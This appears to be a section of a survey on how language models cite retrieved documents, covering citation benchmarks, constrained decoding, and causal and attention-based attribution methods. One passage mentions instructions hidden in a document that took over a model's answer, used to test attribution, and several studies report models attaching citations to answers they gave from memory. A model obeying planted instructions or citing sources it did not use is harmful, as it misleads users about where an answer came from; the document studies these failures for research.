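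## Benchmark tests: do the cited documents support the answer, and are any missing?

A model can easily copy a label from the prompt, but it still has to choose the right one, and some answers need more than one. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document [2] names Kinshasa as the capital, and document [4] reports a coup there on 28 March 2004.

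Suppose the model writes "The coup in Kinshasa took place on 28 March 2004" and cites only [4]. ALCE's citation recall should be perfect, because [4] supports the whole sentence. But a reader who doesn't know that Kinshasa is the capital cannot tell whether the sentence answers the question.

The systems in this section all use numbered markers, quotations or other labels made of ordinary text. Their results on citation format may not apply to identifier tokens, but their results on choosing documents largely should, since the model has to find the same evidence whatever the label looks like.

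### How CiteControl separates wrong answers from missing citations

Buchmann and Gurevych's benchmark, CiteControl, gives a model about 20 documents per question, three worked examples and an instruction to cite by number. It combines four datasets that specify which documents each answer needs, so it does not rely on an entailment model.

| Dataset | Documents needed | Task |
|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 1 | Find a phrase in an invented document |
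| BoolQ-M | 1 | Answer yes or no about an invented person or thing |
| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | Follow a chain of facts through Wikipedia paragraphs |
| NeoQA | Usually 2 | Follow a chain of two facts, or work out the time between two events, in invented news articles |

If a model answers "1960" to the question about the coup, no citation can support it. The main score, filtered recall, therefore leaves out wrong answers:

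1. Keep a question only if the model's answer scores above 0.7 out of 1 when compared with the correct one.
2. Take the first k citations, where k is the number of documents needed plus one.
3. Calculate the share of the needed documents among those citations, and average it over the questions.

The question about the coup needs two documents, so k is 3:

| Answer | Cited | Filtered recall |
|---|---|---|
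| 28 March 2004 | [2] [4] | 100% |
| 28 March 2004 | [3] [4] | 50% |
| 28 March 2004 | [4] | 50% |
| 28 March 2004 | [1] [3] [5] [2] [4] | 0%, because only the first three count |
| 1960 | [2] [4] | Not counted |

The filter can change the result a lot. Qwen3-32B's recall on MuSiQue is 62.5% over all questions and 76.1% over those it answered correctly. The filter also means each model is scored on different questions. GPT-5.2 answered 68.6% of the MuSiQue questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B only 36.4%. The questions a weaker model gets right are probably easier, so the scores may understate the gap between models.

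### Models miss the links in a chain

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models. The table shows filtered recall for six of them:

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
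| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

When one document was enough, every model with more than 3 billion parameters cited it almost every time. All of them did worse when the answer needed several documents. Larger models did not always do better, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored below the 8-billion-parameter one on MuSiQue.

On MuSiQue, most models cited too few documents. GPT-5.2 answered about 1,660 questions correctly but left out at least one needed document on 504 of them (30%). On those 504, it gave one citation too few on average, and 88.8% of the citations it gave were right. Llama-3.1-8B left out at least one needed document on about 83% of the questions it answered correctly.

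The missing document usually comes early in the chain. Recall was highest for the document that contains the answer, such as [4] in the coup example, and lower for the documents that lead to it, such as [2]. The absence of the answer from those earlier documents doesn't fully explain the difference. In BoolQ-M the answer is only "yes" or "no", yet most models cited the right document. In NeoQA, most models did better when they had to calculate a time span that neither article states than when one article contained the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when one document contains the answer, the model cites it and neglects the other.

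A model might also leave out [2] because it already knows the capital. To test the effect of memory, Buchmann and Gurevych compared questions a model could answer without documents with questions it could not. On MuSiQue, recall was higher for questions the model could answer from memory, which counts against this explanation. But a model may know one fact in the chain without knowing the final answer, and the comparison would not detect that.

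### Tests of newer models

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) numbered every line of texts with up to a million characters and asked models to list the lines behind each answer. One question asks which character cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. A line in the text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. In one version of the test, a second line gives the fact that links the dish to the answer.

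| Model | Cited the line about the character | Cited the linking fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |

Some models now cite both lines almost every time, so the omissions in CiteControl are avoidable. Others still fail to cite most of the linking facts. These facts are common knowledge, so a model can answer correctly without reading the second line.

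Asking for line numbers also raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. It did not help GPT-OSS-120B, and it had no effect on any model in an easier test. Yu and colleagues found that training a model to cite made its answers worse, but Banerjee and colleagues only changed the prompt.

In *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) asked eight models questions about scientific papers and had them cite by quoting passages. A language model rated every system's answers between 4.7 and 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but the citations differed much more. *Coverage* is the share of a paper's required sections that the model cited, and *precision* is the share of the model's citations that matched a required passage.

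| Model | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.6% | 66.0% |

On questions that needed several sections, coverage ranged from 54% to 96% across the eight models. Each model answered only 100 questions, so small differences mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the questions and the expected citations, which may have helped it.

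### Adding attention and search scores

Buchmann and Gurevych also tried to recover missing citations without retraining the model. Their method, Citention, gives each document three kinds of score and adds them up:

- *The marker score* is the length-adjusted probability of the marker, or 0 if the model did not cite the document.
- *The attention score* measures how much the answer's tokens attend to the document's tokens.
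- *The search score* measures how well the document matches the question and answer, using either shared keywords or embeddings.

A model has many attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel. For one head, the attention score of a document is

(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and aᵢⱼ is the attention from answer token i to document token j. Citention combines the heads in three ways. One averages them all. Another keeps only the 16 or 32 heads that were best at picking out relevant documents in 150 training examples. The third learns a weight for each head, so that the total predicts how much the answer's probability would change if the document were removed.

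Suppose the model cites only [4] for the coup, and Citention has learned weights of 1 for the marker, 2 for attention and 1 for search. With invented scores, the totals would be:

| Document | Marker | Attention | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4] reports the coup | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| [2] names the capital | 0 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| [3] irrelevant | 0 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| [1] irrelevant | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

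Citention cites the k highest-scoring documents. Here k is 3, so it recovers [2] but also adds [3], which is irrelevant.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested the full combination on CiteControl and two other datasets, one with questions about scientific papers and one with summaries of government reports. The score for those two datasets is the share of statements that an automatic judge rated as supported by the top two passages.

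| Model | MuSiQue: own citations | MuSiQue: Citention | Other datasets: own citations | Other datasets: Citention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.1 | 76.8 | 7.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 80.9 | 52.7 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.1 | 79.1 | 44.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 83.9 | 53.1 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1 | 85.4 | 55.9 | 60.5 |

The gains are large for the Llama models and smaller for Qwen3-32B. Some of the gain on MuSiQue probably comes from citing more documents. Citention always returns k documents, and k depends on how many the question needs, which is information a real system would not have. On a two-document question, a model that stops after one citation can reach at most 50% recall, while Citention returns three documents, and the extra one does not lower its recall.

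Attention worked poorly for yes/no answers, probably because a "yes" has little in common with any particular document. On BoolQ-M, Qwen3-32B's own citations had 99.9% recall, compared with 79.6% for the best attention method and 15.0% for the plain average of all heads. Attention also missed documents early in a chain. The search scores did better on these because the search includes the question, which often shares words with them. The model's reasoning before its answer also made the attention scores worse, so Buchmann and Gurevych excluded it from the calculation. The method needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

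Only attention and search can find an uncited document, because its marker score is 0. With identifier tokens, software could also read a score for [2] when the model cites only [4]. This would help only if [2] scored higher than irrelevant documents, which no one appears to have tested. LoDIT's training, for example, would teach the model to give a relevant document a low score if the reference citations omitted it.

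### From the document to the exact passage

A correct document label can still leave the reader with a lot of text to search. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, had models follow each claim with a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation. Their system, FullCite, does this in three ways:

1. *Prompting.* The instructions describe the format, and the model may or may not follow it.
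2. *Constrained decoding.* Software tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation, and blocks every token that would break the format or depart from the document's text.
3. *Later alignment.* The model writes freely, and software then replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar passage from the cited document.

Alignment compares the sets of words in two passages and requires a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the sets are identical. In one example, the model wrote "responsive" where the document has "responsible". The two sentences share 13 of their 15 distinct words, a similarity of 0.87, so the software corrects the quotation.

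The table gives two F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, the first for citing the right documents and the second for quoting the right passages:

| Method | ASQA | BioASQ (biomedical questions) | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Constrained decoding | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Later alignment | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |

Finding the passage was harder than finding the document in every case. Both stricter methods improved Qwen's quotations on all three datasets, but they made its choice of documents worse on BioASQ. They also made quotations on BioASQ worse for Gemma 3 12B, the other model tested. The passage scores measure overlap with one set of reference passages, so a quotation that supports the claim equally well but comes from elsewhere in the document counts as an error.

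### What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose there are five documents and the model is about to write a document number:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "7", which matches no document | 50% | 0% |
| "2" | 30% | 75% |
| "4" | 10% | 25% |
| Anything that is not a number | 10% | 0% |

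The constraint guarantees that the result is a real document, but the model's first choice was a document that does not exist. An obvious error has become a citation of document 2 that looks reliable, even though the model has found no new evidence for it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that constrained decoding in general controls the form of an output but not its content.

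FullCite's constraint also guarantees that the quotation comes from the cited document, but not that it supports the claim. A valid link doesn't guarantee support either. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examined 761,495 citations by ten models that search the web and found that 30.6% of the citations distorted their sources.

Constrained decoding did make models cite sources more often. They cited a source for 90.4% of the yes/no questions in BioASQ, compared with only 35.6% with prompting alone. But under both methods, most citations went to the documents that came first in the prompt. With five documents in the prompt, the first two received 81.8% of the citations on BioASQ with prompting alone and 83.9% with constrained decoding, compared with the 40% they would have received from an even spread.

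Strict rules also led to many refusals. FullCite retries when the model fails to produce a valid output, and returns a refusal after three failed retries. On ASQA, 56.6% of questions ended in a refusal, compared with 0.2% under prompting. The ASQA document scores are surprisingly high given how many questions were refused, which suggests that Yeginbergen and colleagues left refusals out of the scores. If so, part of the improvement may come from dropping the harder questions. The quotations probably caused most of the refusals, because they have to match the source word for word, while a document number needs only a few tokens.

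Constraining a single identifier token is simpler, since the software only has to restrict the output to the labels in the prompt for one step. LoDIT needs no constraint. Neither approach guarantees that the cited document supports the claim.

### Labels for sentences

Quoting is an unreliable way to point to a passage. In Imran and Solanky's test, 16% to 30% of each model's quotations did not appear in the paper, even after software corrected for line breaks and similar noise.

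Rainey, Acar and Sezer (2026), in *SPIRE*, avoid the problem by labelling each sentence or list item and having the model return only the labels. Suppose the question is who described the Analytical Engine, an early design for a mechanical computer, and the prompt contains two labelled sentences. Sentence lab_1 is about Ada Lovelace writing the first algorithm, and lab_2 is about her notes describing the Analytical Engine, so the model should return lab_2. Software then converts this label into the sentence's exact position on the original web page, so the model cannot misquote it.

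Rainey and colleagues first ran an ordinary search for sentences, then had Qwen3-32B select the ones needed to answer the question. Another language model judged whether each selected passage was helpful:

| Method | HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 479 of 2,225 helpful (21.5%) | 1,236 of 2,010 (61.5%) |
| With selection by label | 538 of 822 (65.5%) | 1,673 of 2,058 (81.3%) |

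On HotpotQA, most of the improvement came from removing unhelpful passages, while on ASQA the model also found many more helpful ones. The labels may have contributed little, because the second method also lets the model read each passage in context and reject it. A fairer test of the labels would have the same model select the same passages by quoting them. The judge rated each passage separately, so the results do not show whether the evidence for an answer was complete.

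SPIRE's labels are ordinary text. Single tokens could replace them, but twenty documents with ten sentences each would need 200 identifier tokens, and each would get less training than a document label. A system could instead use one token for the document and another for the sentence. This would need only 30 tokens, but the model would have to choose both correctly.

### Choosing the sources before writing

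A model that cites as it writes has to choose its claims and the documents that support them in one pass. *CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits this into two steps. A first model reads the documents and maps each point the answer should make to the documents that support it. A second model then turns each point into a sentence and copies the identifiers from the map. For the question about the coup, a good map would link the point "The coup in the capital, Kinshasa, took place on 28 March 2004" to both [2] and [4].

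With n documents and m claims, there are (2ⁿ − 1)ᵐ ways to assign at least one document to every claim. Five documents and three claims give 31³, or 29,791, possible assignments. The map leaves only one for the second model, but the first model still has to find the right one.

Yan and colleagues used a trained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to make the maps and tested several models as writers. The table uses the Trust-Align scores, with each cell showing the result without a map and then with one:

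| Writer | Dataset | Citation groundedness | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | ASQA | 70.7 → 92.3 | 66.2 → 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ASQA | 73.2 → 94.5 | 70.5 → 65.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | ExpertQA | 49.8 → 89.2 | 46.7 → 32.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ExpertQA | 53.8 → 90.9 | 47.7 → 36.7 |

The cited documents supported the answers much better. On ASQA, the share of GPT-5.5's individual facts that the documents did not support fell from 38.0% to 7.2%. But the answers became less correct, especially on ExpertQA. A likely reason is that the second model can only use what is in the map, and the maps lost supporting evidence in 15.42% of cases on average. CAGE therefore suits uses where an unsupported claim does more harm than a missing one.

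The map filters out irrelevant documents, but its structure also helps. When Yan and colleagues kept the same documents but removed the map's structure, the TRUST score of a small Qwen writer on ASQA fell from 69.9 to 52.6.

CAGE also shows that ordinary labels can perform about as well as identifier tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model writing the answers, CAGE scored 85.3 for citation groundedness on ASQA and 53.4 on ELI5, compared with 82.7 and 53.3 for LoDIT. The comparison is rough because the base models differ and CAGE needs a second model to make the map.

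These scores do not measure whether CAGE finds the missing links in a chain. A map that linked the coup only to [4] could still get a perfect score for citation groundedness. Testing this ability would require MuSiQue or a similar dataset.

### Which errors a better token could remove

| Error | Could a better token remove it? |
|---|---|
| The label is malformed | Yes, because the model cannot write half a token |
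| The label matches no document | Yes, if software allows only the labels in the prompt; this also works for numbered markers |
| The quotation is inexact | Yes, if each sentence has its own label |
| The model finds the document but writes the wrong label | Possibly, with training that links labels to documents |
| The model favours documents near the start | No |
| The model leaves out a link in a chain | No |
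| The cited document does not support the claim | No |
| The search did not find the document | No |

Capable models have little room to improve on the first two errors, writing malformed or nonexistent labels. GPT-5.2 used ordinary numbered markers to choose among 20 documents, and it cited the right one for every RepliQA and BoolQ-M question it answered correctly. It could not have done so if it often made these errors.

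Small models could gain more. Llama-3.2-1B's own citations had a recall of only 41.4% on RepliQA questions it had answered correctly. When Buchmann and Gurevych instead chose documents using selected attention heads, recall was 99.9%. Even allowing for the two attempts that Citention gets on a one-document question, the model's internals clearly contained the information needed to cite the right document, but the model failed to turn it into the right number. Training like LoDIT's, which ties a label's score to its document, directly addresses this failure.

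The last error in the table can occur before the model reads anything. Banerjee and colleagues tested a search over 609 news articles, using questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles. The top ten results contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. For the other 81%, the model could not have cited the complete evidence, because some of it was not in the prompt and so had no label to cite.

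## Causal tests and studies of model internals: did the model use the document it cites?

To tell a faithful citation from one that a model attached to an answer from memory, researchers plant words in a document, alter a fact, delete a passage or overwrite part of the model's internal computation, then observe how the model responds.

These studies use numbered markers, numbered sentences or no labels, and none tests identifier tokens. Their findings about where an answer comes from should apply to any kind of label, but those about how a model begins a citation may not.

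### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that a document should not attract a citation merely because it contains the right words. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents:

1. The model answered real search questions from five passages each and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short cited statement from each answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
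3. They added those words, without any context, to the end of a different document.
4. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that statement.

| Document that received the words | Questions | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

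The statement reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers. The 12% is 116 of the 936 cases in which it reappeared, and the other two percentages were presumably calculated the same way.

Two stray words are not evidence, so these citations suggest that the model was matching words. But the paper's summary goes too far in saying that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited in a set-up designed to attract citations, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. A passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" may also look like weak support, which could explain why the model cited relevant documents far more often than random ones.

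The test also doesn't show where the answer came from, because the passage that the model originally cited was still in the prompt. The model could have read the answer there and then cited the altered document as well. The experiment shows that Command R+ sometimes chooses citations by matching words, but not that it answered from memory. Command R+ may be especially prone to matching words because its standard prompt has it write an answer without citations and then a second version with them, so a model that cites as it writes could behave differently.

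### Changing a fact in the right document

The value-swap test of Abbas and colleagues, which puts a false value, usually a date, into the retrieved passages, addresses the source of the answer directly. They ran it on 800 ASQA questions per model, with five passages per question and numbered markers:

| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Document answers with a citation |
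|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models usually followed the documents, but they cited sources about equally often whether or not they did. In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote the true date, 1037, and cited two of those passages.

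The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. The table shows results for false dates 18 to 40 years from the truth. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was only 2 to 5 years away, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the 4.6% figure is probably the best guide to ordinary use. The rate also varied with the prompt, from 5.4% without worked examples to 12.6% with four.

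An early version of Abbas and colleagues' test overstated how often models answered from memory, because it changed the text of the passages but not the titles. For example, the text of a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029, and a model that took 2016 from the title would seem to be answering from memory. When they changed the titles as well, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

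A model can also know an answer without relying on that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any documents for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220. So a model that knows the capital of Germany may still take "Berlin" from the document.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect the memory answers with entailment models, which did no better than chance. None of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for these answers contained the value it gave, so a careful check should have caught them all. The entailment models apparently did not detect that the numbers differed. Abbas and colleagues argue instead that such checks must fail because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That is true in ordinary use, but it does not explain this result.

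### Inside the decision to cite

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that make it start a citation. They gave the model a simple question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and one document. The relevant version of the document gives Kampala as the capital of Uganda, and the irrelevant version gives an unrelated fact in a sentence of the same form. They instructed the model to add [1] if it used the document and to answer from its own knowledge without a citation if the document was irrelevant.

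After the answer "Kampala", the model can write an opening bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss subtracted the full stop's logit from the bracket's to measure how strongly the model favors citing.

They then used a technique called *activation patching*. An activation is a list of numbers that a component of the model produces while processing a text. The researchers run both versions, copy one activation from one run into the other and see how the output changes. They calculate

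score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the difference between the two logits. Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying an activation from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises the difference from −2 to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so that activation restores half of the effect. Copying in the other direction shows how much the model's tendency to cite depends on a component.

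#### Three stages

Van Dort and Heuss describe a process that runs through the model's 32 layers:

1. *Matching the entity.* In the first layer, the model adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document. It then carries this information to the word "Uganda" in the question. Changing the activation at that second "Uganda" can restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. The activation seems to record that the document mentions the same country.
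2. *Middle-layer checks.* Many components between layers 10 and 20 each contribute a little. Copying a single attention head's output into the irrelevant run typically restores 10% to 30% of the effect. But corrupting one head in layer 15 removes over 60% of it.
3. *The late decision.* Later components gather these signals at the end of the answer and raise the bracket's logit relative to the full stop's.

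The process is easy to disrupt and hard to trigger, perhaps because it requires several conditions at once. The 60% presumably refers to the logit difference, not to the number of citations. In the example above, a 60% loss would shrink the difference, but the bracket would still be more likely than the full stop.

#### Strengthening and weakening the components

To check that these components matter, Van Dort and Heuss scaled the components' outputs. Multiplying them by 1.2 recovered over 90% of missed citations in the one-document questions. Multiplying the outputs of a more strictly selected set of components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

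The same approach helped much less on HotpotQA, where a question needs several documents. A citation counted as correct only if the model cited all of the needed documents and no others. Strengthening the components by a factor of 1.2 raised the share of correct citations among 6,808 questions from 0.001 to 0.024. The model also cited some of the needed documents more often. One would expect this if the components control whether the model opens a citation bracket but not which document numbers it puts inside.

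#### Does entity matching make a citation unfaithful?

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model's citations rely on shallow matching, which runs in parallel with the process that produces the answer. They argue that if the document had shaped both the answer and the citation, the activation at the answer word should have been among the most important for the citation, but it was not.

This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because it did not trace how the model produced the word "Kampala". A model taking the answer from the document would also have to find the sentence about Uganda, so the same matching step could serve both the answer and the citation. The experiment also found a cluster of effects at the answer word in the later layers, which fits poorly with the claim that this position matters little. A more informative test would use a document that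 names the wrong capital of Uganda. If the model still wrote "Kampala" and opened a bracket, a matching country name would have been enough to trigger the citation.

The study covers one model and short questions built from a template. With only one document, it could not show how a model chooses between sources. Identifier tokens would make that choice easier to study, because researchers could measure the logit of AA minus the logit of BB, swap the contents of the two documents, and find the components that make the difference change sign. However, a model with identifier tokens decides whether to cite and which document to cite in a single step, so the stages may differ from those that lead to a bracket.

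### Deleting a document

Activation patching takes a lot of work for each type of question. A removal test is simpler and applies to any answer. The software keeps the answer fixed, deletes a document from the prompt and measures how much less probable the answer becomes:

drop = ln p(answer, all documents) − ln p(answer, one document deleted)

Suppose the prompt contains AA about the rib eye, BB about the rib steak and CC about tax law. The model has written "A rib steak comes from the", and the answer to test is "rib primal". With invented probabilities:

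| Deleted document | Probability of "rib primal" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | – |
| AA | 0.54 | ln(0.60 / 0.54) = 0.11 |
| BB | 0.15 | ln(0.60 / 0.15) = 1.39 |
| CC | 0.60 | 0 |

A drop of 1.39 means the answer is a quarter as probable without BB. Each deletion requires running the model again, but the model doesn't have to write a new answer.

Testing every sentence of a long prompt this way takes many model runs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) needs fewer. In each run, it deletes a random set of sentences, half of them on average. It then fits a linear model that predicts the answer's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability, from the sentences that remain. Each sentence's weight in this model is its score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences affect the answer. In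 one example, 32 runs were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences.

Like MIRAGE, ContextCite can trace a false statement to the passage that the model misread, even though no document supports the statement. *ProvenAI* (2026) applies the removal test to citations as well, recording whether deleting a document changes the answer or the citations. It separately scores whether the citations match the expected documents. A deletion that changed only the citations would be a sign of post-rationalization.

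Researchers can test these methods by creating cases where they know what caused the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a document, and those instructions took over the model's answer. ContextCite gave them the highest score over 95% of the time. Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, replaced one of five documents with a false one and collected 3,000 wrong answers. Their score compares how much the model's answers vary in meaning with all five documents and with only one. It ranked the false document first in 86% of cases.

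Asking the model to name the false document succeeded 73% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, only 1 to 7 percentage points less often than the score in each comparison. This is encouraging for labels that models produce themselves, but a model may be able to spot a suspicious document without knowing which one it used. These cases are also easy, because only one document contains the planted material.

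### Redundant documents

Retrieved documents often repeat each other. Suppose a fourth document, DD, gives the same information as BB:

| Rib steak documents in the prompt | Probability of "rib primal" |
|---|---|
| BB and DD | 0.60 |
| Only one of them | 0.58 |
| Neither | 0.15 |

Deleting either document lowers the log-probability by only 0.03, so neither seems to matter. Deleting both lowers it by 1.39.

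The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit between them. It averages how much a document adds over all the combinations of other documents it could join. Here, BB adds 1.35 if DD is absent and 0.03 if DD is present, so its score is the average, 0.69, and DD's score is the same. The number of combinations grows quickly, from 32 for five documents to 2⁹⁸ for 98 sentences. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by calculating Shapley values for a simpler predictor, which guesses each word of the answer from similar passages in the documents. That makes an exact calculation feasible, but the scores describe the simpler predictor and may not match what the language model did.

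ContextCite's random deletions also help, because they sometimes remove both copies. The method becomes less sensitive as the number of copies grows. If five documents each contain the full answer, one of them makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in 1 in 16 random deletions. Its expected score is about a sixteenth of the full effect, while its Shapley value is a fifth. ContextCite also tends to set weights to zero, which could eliminate even that small score.

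The model's memory is another redundant source, and deleting documents from the prompt does not remove it. If "Berlin" has a probability of 0.97 with the documents and 0.95 without them, the drop of only 0.02 shows that the model did not need the documents, but it may have used them anyway.

Removal tests and value swaps can disagree because a swap makes the passage conflict with the model's memory, so the model has to answer from one or the other, while deletion removes the passage and leaves the memory. Abbas and colleagues checked how well several methods separated the answers that their swap test had traced to memory from those it had traced to documents. They measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on.

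### Turning the removal test into training

A system that runs dozens of deletions for every answer is slow. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, instead use the test to train a model that writes its own citations. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that already cited numbered sentences. For each statement, the model proposed ten citations, and the software scored each one by

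reward = ln p(statement, only the cited text) − ln p(statement, everything except the cited text)

The reward is high if the cited text is enough to produce the statement and the rest of the prompt is not. For the original three documents, AA, BB and CC, it would give:

| Cited | Probability with only the cited text | Probability without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.15 | 0.54 | −1.28 |
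| BB | 0.54 | 0.15 | 1.28 |
| AA and BB | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1.61 |

Citing both documents gets the highest reward, even though BB alone supports the statement. The reward favours longer citations because each extra source can make the statement slightly more probable. If DD repeats BB, citing only one of them gets no reward, since the other can replace it, so the model has to cite both to be rewarded.

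Chuang and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 questions to prefer the highest-scoring citations to its original ones. When the original citations were shorter, they added random nearby sentences to them so that the model wouldn't just learn to cite more text. Citation F1 on HotpotQA rose from 64.1 to 71.5 with this padding but fell to 60.5 without it.

Across five tasks, training raised average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.9, and also choosing the best of ten citations for each statement raised it to 79.1. ContextCite, using 256 deletions per statement and a different model, scored 68.9. The trained model's answers were about as accurate as before.

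GPT-4o judged the citations by whether the cited text supported the statement. The results therefore show that a causal signal can teach a model to cite better support, but not that the model became more likely to cite what it used. Testing that would require measuring the drop in probability before and after training.

### Predicting the effect of deletion from attention

Attention can provide an estimate with less computation, because the model computes it anyway. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use the attention a passage receives to predict the effect of deleting it. Their method, AT2, learns a weight for each attention head, as does one version of Buchmann and Gurevych's Citention.

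The weights matter because different heads attend to different words. In one example, for a question about the length of a football player's field goals, one head attends to the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the document, while others attend to unrelated words. Weighting all heads equally gave reasonable results for some models and poor ones for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini.

AT2 learns its weights by measuring the effects of 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 examples, which takes 64,000 runs. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, while a method like ContextCite needs at least 32 runs. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 has therefore used less computation in total, including its training. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that perform many deletions for each answer, even when it learned its weights from general instructions unrelated to the test questions.

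AT2 needs no document labels, so software could use it to check identifier tokens. However, it learns to predict the effects of deletion, so redundant documents and the model's memory cause the same problems for AT2 as for deletion tests.

### A test for identifier tokens

LoDIT's claim to causal attribution requires a label's score to show whether the model used a document, not just whether the document supports the sentence. Ordinary answers can't separate the two, because the documents a model uses usually support what it writes. A test has to include the exceptions:

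| | Document supports the sentence | Document does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model used the document** | Both kinds of score should be high | Only a score that tracks use should be high |
| **Model did not use it** | Only a score that tracks support should be high | Both kinds of score should be low |

A value swap can supply the cases in the bottom left:

1. A model trained like LoDIT answers questions from labelled documents. The researchers keep sentences with a date or number that appears in the passages but not in the question, and save the logits of the labels.
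2. They replace that value with a nearby false one in every passage and title, then ask again.
3. They sort the original sentences by whether the model followed the changed passage or repeated the original value.
4. They compare the logits saved in step 1 for the two groups.

The comparison should use the logits from before the change. After the swap, the passage contradicts the remembered date, so a low score for the label might only show that the passage no longer supports the sentence. In the original prompt, the passage supports the sentence whether the model later followed the changed passage or kept the remembered date. If the label's score there is higher for the sentences where the model later followed the passage, the score contains some information about whether the model used it.

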